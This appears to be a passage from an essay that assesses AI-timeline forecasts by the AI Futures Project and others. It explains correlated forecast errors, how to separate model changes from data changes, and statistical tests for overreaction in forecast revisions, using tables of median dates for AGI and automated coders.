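All these forecasts were tested against the same period of AI progress. If a well-calibrated forecaster answers ten unrelated questions, the chance that five or more outcomes land above the forecaster's 80th percentile is about 3%, so we would suspect bias if it happened. If all ten outcomes depend on the general pace of AI progress and move together perfectly, the chance is 20%. Todd's table is much closer to the second case. It is good evidence that AI moved faster than people expected in 2025 and 2026, but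 much weaker evidence that people will underestimate progress again.

A single outcome also can't show that a low probability was wrong. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving, by the end of 2027, a problem like the one it solved in September 2026. He calls this forecast "woefully off", and he is probably right, but events with a 7% chance sometimes happen. To tell bad luck from bad judgement, we'd need many forecasts from him on questions that don't all depend on the same thing.

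The cause of an error is also hard to identify. Faster progress in mathematics could have come from better reinforcement learning, more compute at run time or a skill that carried over unexpectedly from coding. A forecaster can't tell which from the test score alone, but could at least see whether compute or algorithmic progress was off if the forecast included expected values for both.

### Later, then earlier

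AI Futures Project has published its medians often enough that outsiders can track how they changed. In the table, AGI means a Top-Expert-Dominating AI. The AGI figures up to January 2026 come from AI Futures Project, and those for April are based on its statement that both medians shifted earlier by about a year and a half.

| Date of forecast | AGI, Kokotajlo | AGI, Lifland | AC, Kokotajlo | AC, Lifland |
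|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | – | – |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | – | – |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | – | – |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | – | – | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The 2025 forecast revisions came mostly from the model. Lifland shifted his forecast by two years in July, after corrections to the old model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. He shifted it another two years based on early results from the rebuilt model. Kokotajlo relied more on judgement. He moved his forecast to the end of 2029 after a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, and in November he said that events were running somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*.

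The reasons for the April 2026 revision were mostly new data. *q1 2026 timelines update* lists results from three new models and a shorter doubling time for the time horizon, which Kokotajlo cut from 5.5 months to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. But some of the new data reflected a change in measurement. METR's new tasks shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89 for the same period. Over ten doublings, that brings a date forward by more than six months without any new AI. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an AC would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, this brings the date forward by about another six months.

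Kokotajlo's median moved about seven months in the August update. The update changed the methods, the data and the assumption about slowdowns together, so outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed.

A forecaster can avoid this problem by running the old model on the new data before switching models. Suppose the old model gave 2031 with the old data and gives 2030 with the new data, while the new model gives 2032 with the new data. The new data moved the forecast one year earlier, and the change of model moved it two years later. Someone who sees only the change from 2031 to 2032 would wrongly think that AI progress had slowed down.

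### Overreaction or honest updating?

If a forecaster knows which way the next revision will go, the current forecast is wrong. A forecaster who says 40% today and fully expects to say 60% next month should say 60% now. The probabilities the forecaster might hold later, weighted by their likelihood, must average to today's, just as the conditional forecasts for a crux do. A revision can still be more likely in one direction than the other, as long as the less likely change is larger.

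The rule applies to probabilities, not to median dates. Suppose a milestone has the same chance of arriving every year and the median wait is four years. It then has a 16% chance of arriving in the first year. If it doesn't, and nothing else changes, the median wait is still four years, so the median date moves a year later. The forecaster knows in advance that this shift has an 84% chance of happening. The probability of arrival by the original median date does follow the rule. It is 50% today, and in a year it will be either 100% (a 16% chance) or about 41% (an 84% chance), for a weighted average of 50%.

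Since median dates naturally drift later, a long run of revisions to earlier dates is suspicious. Lifland's median for AGI went from 2060 in 2021 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and finally 2031 in April 2025. Kokotajlo's fell from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 at the end of 2022 without once moving later. This looks like underreaction, because after the third or fourth move in the same direction, they could have guessed the direction of the next one.

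The later swings could be a sign of the opposite mistake, and there is a test for that too. If $p_0$ is the first probability and $p_T$ the last, a consistent forecaster's changes should satisfy

$$E\left[\sum (\text{change})^2\right] = p_0(1-p_0) - E\left[p_T(1-p_T)\right]$$

The right side is the amount of uncertainty the forecaster has removed. Large moves are fine if they lead towards an answer, but a forecast that keeps moving and ends up where it began has mostly followed noise. Kokotajlo's chance of AGI by about 2028 fell from 50% in April 2025 to 27% in early 2026, and is back near 50% in the November forecast. The squared changes add up to about 0.11, but the uncertainty removed is roughly zero. Settling the question completely would remove 0.25.

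A single forecast that moves and then returns to where it started doesn't prove overreaction, because the equation holds only on average. The swing was also widespread. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) reports that the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" two months later. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the organisation's podcast, recorded a video about why experts' timelines had grown longer, but the mood had reversed by the time he published it. When so many people change their minds together, they may be responding to the same good evidence or to one another.

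The 2026 revisions seem mostly justified. They followed measurements the group had said it was watching, and Todd's comparison suggests that people had been giving the fast trend too little weight. The size of the 2025 revisions is harder to defend. The old model had faults that needed correcting, but the new one was also unproven, and Lifland's median still moved four years in seven months. A forecaster who gave the two models equal weight would have moved roughly half as far and had less to reverse in 2026.
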